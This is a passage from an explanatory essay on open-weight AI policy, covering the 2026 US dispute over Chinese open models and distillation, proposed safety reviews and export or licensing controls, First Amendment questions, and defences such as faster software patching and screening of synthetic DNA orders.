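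Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards less visible places. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of advanced Nvidia chips despite export controls. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* adds that if the US restricted open models, its researchers could no longer examine them, while people elsewhere would keep using them.

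This evidence shows that people evade bans, but not how much total use a ban would prevent. The argument is also much stronger against banning models already public than against keeping a new one private, because nobody can secretly download weights that a developer never published unless someone steals them.

### The 2026 dispute over Chinese open models

These arguments became a political dispute in the United States after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Between those dates, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), which he called theft. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports doubts that Moonshot could have distilled Kimi K3 from Fable 5, which had been available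 only briefly.

On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, had signed it by 3 August. The signatories accept that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also warn that closed models can be breached, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to deal with unlawful copying through targeted laws. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that customers need to run open models.

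Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company that didn't sign. In a position Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei says the company has never advocated a ban on open weights. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect US companies from competition but wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

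Amodei instead supports tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei also disputes the letter's claim about defenders, because in biology a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years to develop and distribute.

In his headline, Masnick accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good, and in the article he defends distillation as a form of learning. Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, would benefit if its rivals' models became worse or slower to appear. But the two documents are closer than the public argument suggested. Both oppose a general ban and prefer targeted measures against unlawful copying. Their main disagreement is over whether broad access helps defenders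 more than attackers, which Amodei wants to test for each model.

Mandatory tests would matter only if a government could stop the release of a model that failed them, and the US government can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons risks out of self-interest.

The US government took a different course, at least at first. In August, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the government's new voluntary safety reviews apparently left out open models. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but thinks exempting them from the reviews makes no sense, since they can misbehave in the same ways as closed ones.

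### Controls on models that are already public

MacCarthy would ban models that fail a safety review and enforce the ban through hubs and cloud companies. Critics reply that attackers abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy answers that most people would still need a hub to get a dangerous model or a cloud company to run it, and that governments ban many things that determined criminals can still obtain.

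This argument is persuasive for the largest models. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, so a cloud company that refused to run a banned model could stop many people from using it. Refusal would be less effective as smaller models became as capable, and it would do nothing about private copies.

Export controls face a similar limit. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worked because Anthropic ran both models itself. In January 2025, the Commerce Department tried to control exports of the most advanced closed weights but exempted published ones. Khawam argues that controls can still work after publication if they target the right chokepoints. Controlling downloads looks less promising. A Just Security article warns that developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access while doing little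 about domestic misuse.

Gomes proposes building controls into chips that could verify what is running and limit unapproved work. These controls could in principle apply to a private copy of the weights. But they wouldn't affect chips people already own, and Gomes acknowledges they raise civil liberties concerns.

In the United States, a rule that required a licence to publish weights might also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged a similar licensing rule for encryption code in the 1990s. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that such source code was protected speech, but later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Whether weights are protected speech is harder to decide, because people can't read them as they read source code.

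Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether the First Amendment covers weights, but argues that any licensing system should include its protections anyway. In 1965, the Supreme Court required film licensing to include a quick decision, prompt review by a court, and proof from the censor that the film was unprotected. A licensing system for weights could follow the same rules. However, American courts generally prefer that harmful speech be punished afterwards rather than blocked in advance, and punishing a developer after release wouldn't bring the weights back.

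### Defences that work against any copy

A malicious person with a private copy of the weights can ignore every fix, recall and licence, but still needs a vulnerable target or the materials for a weapon. Protecting targets and restricting materials works whichever model the person uses, and doesn't require anyone to find the copy.

The main defence against hacking is to repair software faster, and delaying a release gives defenders time to do so. Suppose half the harm in the earlier example would come in the first six months, before defenders had repaired the flaws the model could exploit. If defenders used a six-month delay to make those repairs, the average result would rise from $40 million to $80 million, even if the developer's tests found nothing. Defenders would need early access to the model, or a similar one, to know what to repair.

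One defence against biological weapons is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The supplier compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, checks who the customer is, and refuses suspicious orders. A legal requirement would do more than voluntary checks, because a buyer may be able to find a supplier that doesn't screen. Tse and colleagues give mandatory screening as an example of a measure that makes society more resilient. Brooks, who opposes most restrictions on open models, also lists controls on synthetic biology services and weapon ingredients among the ways to reduce the risk.

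Screening DNA orders wouldn't stop someone who could make the DNA themselves or obtain a pathogen another way, and the remaining defences, such as vaccines, are slow. Six months' warning could be enough time to fix much of the vulnerable software before a cyberattack, but far too little to prepare for a new disease. A developer therefore has more reason to withhold a model that is dangerous in biology than one that is dangerous in cybersecurity.
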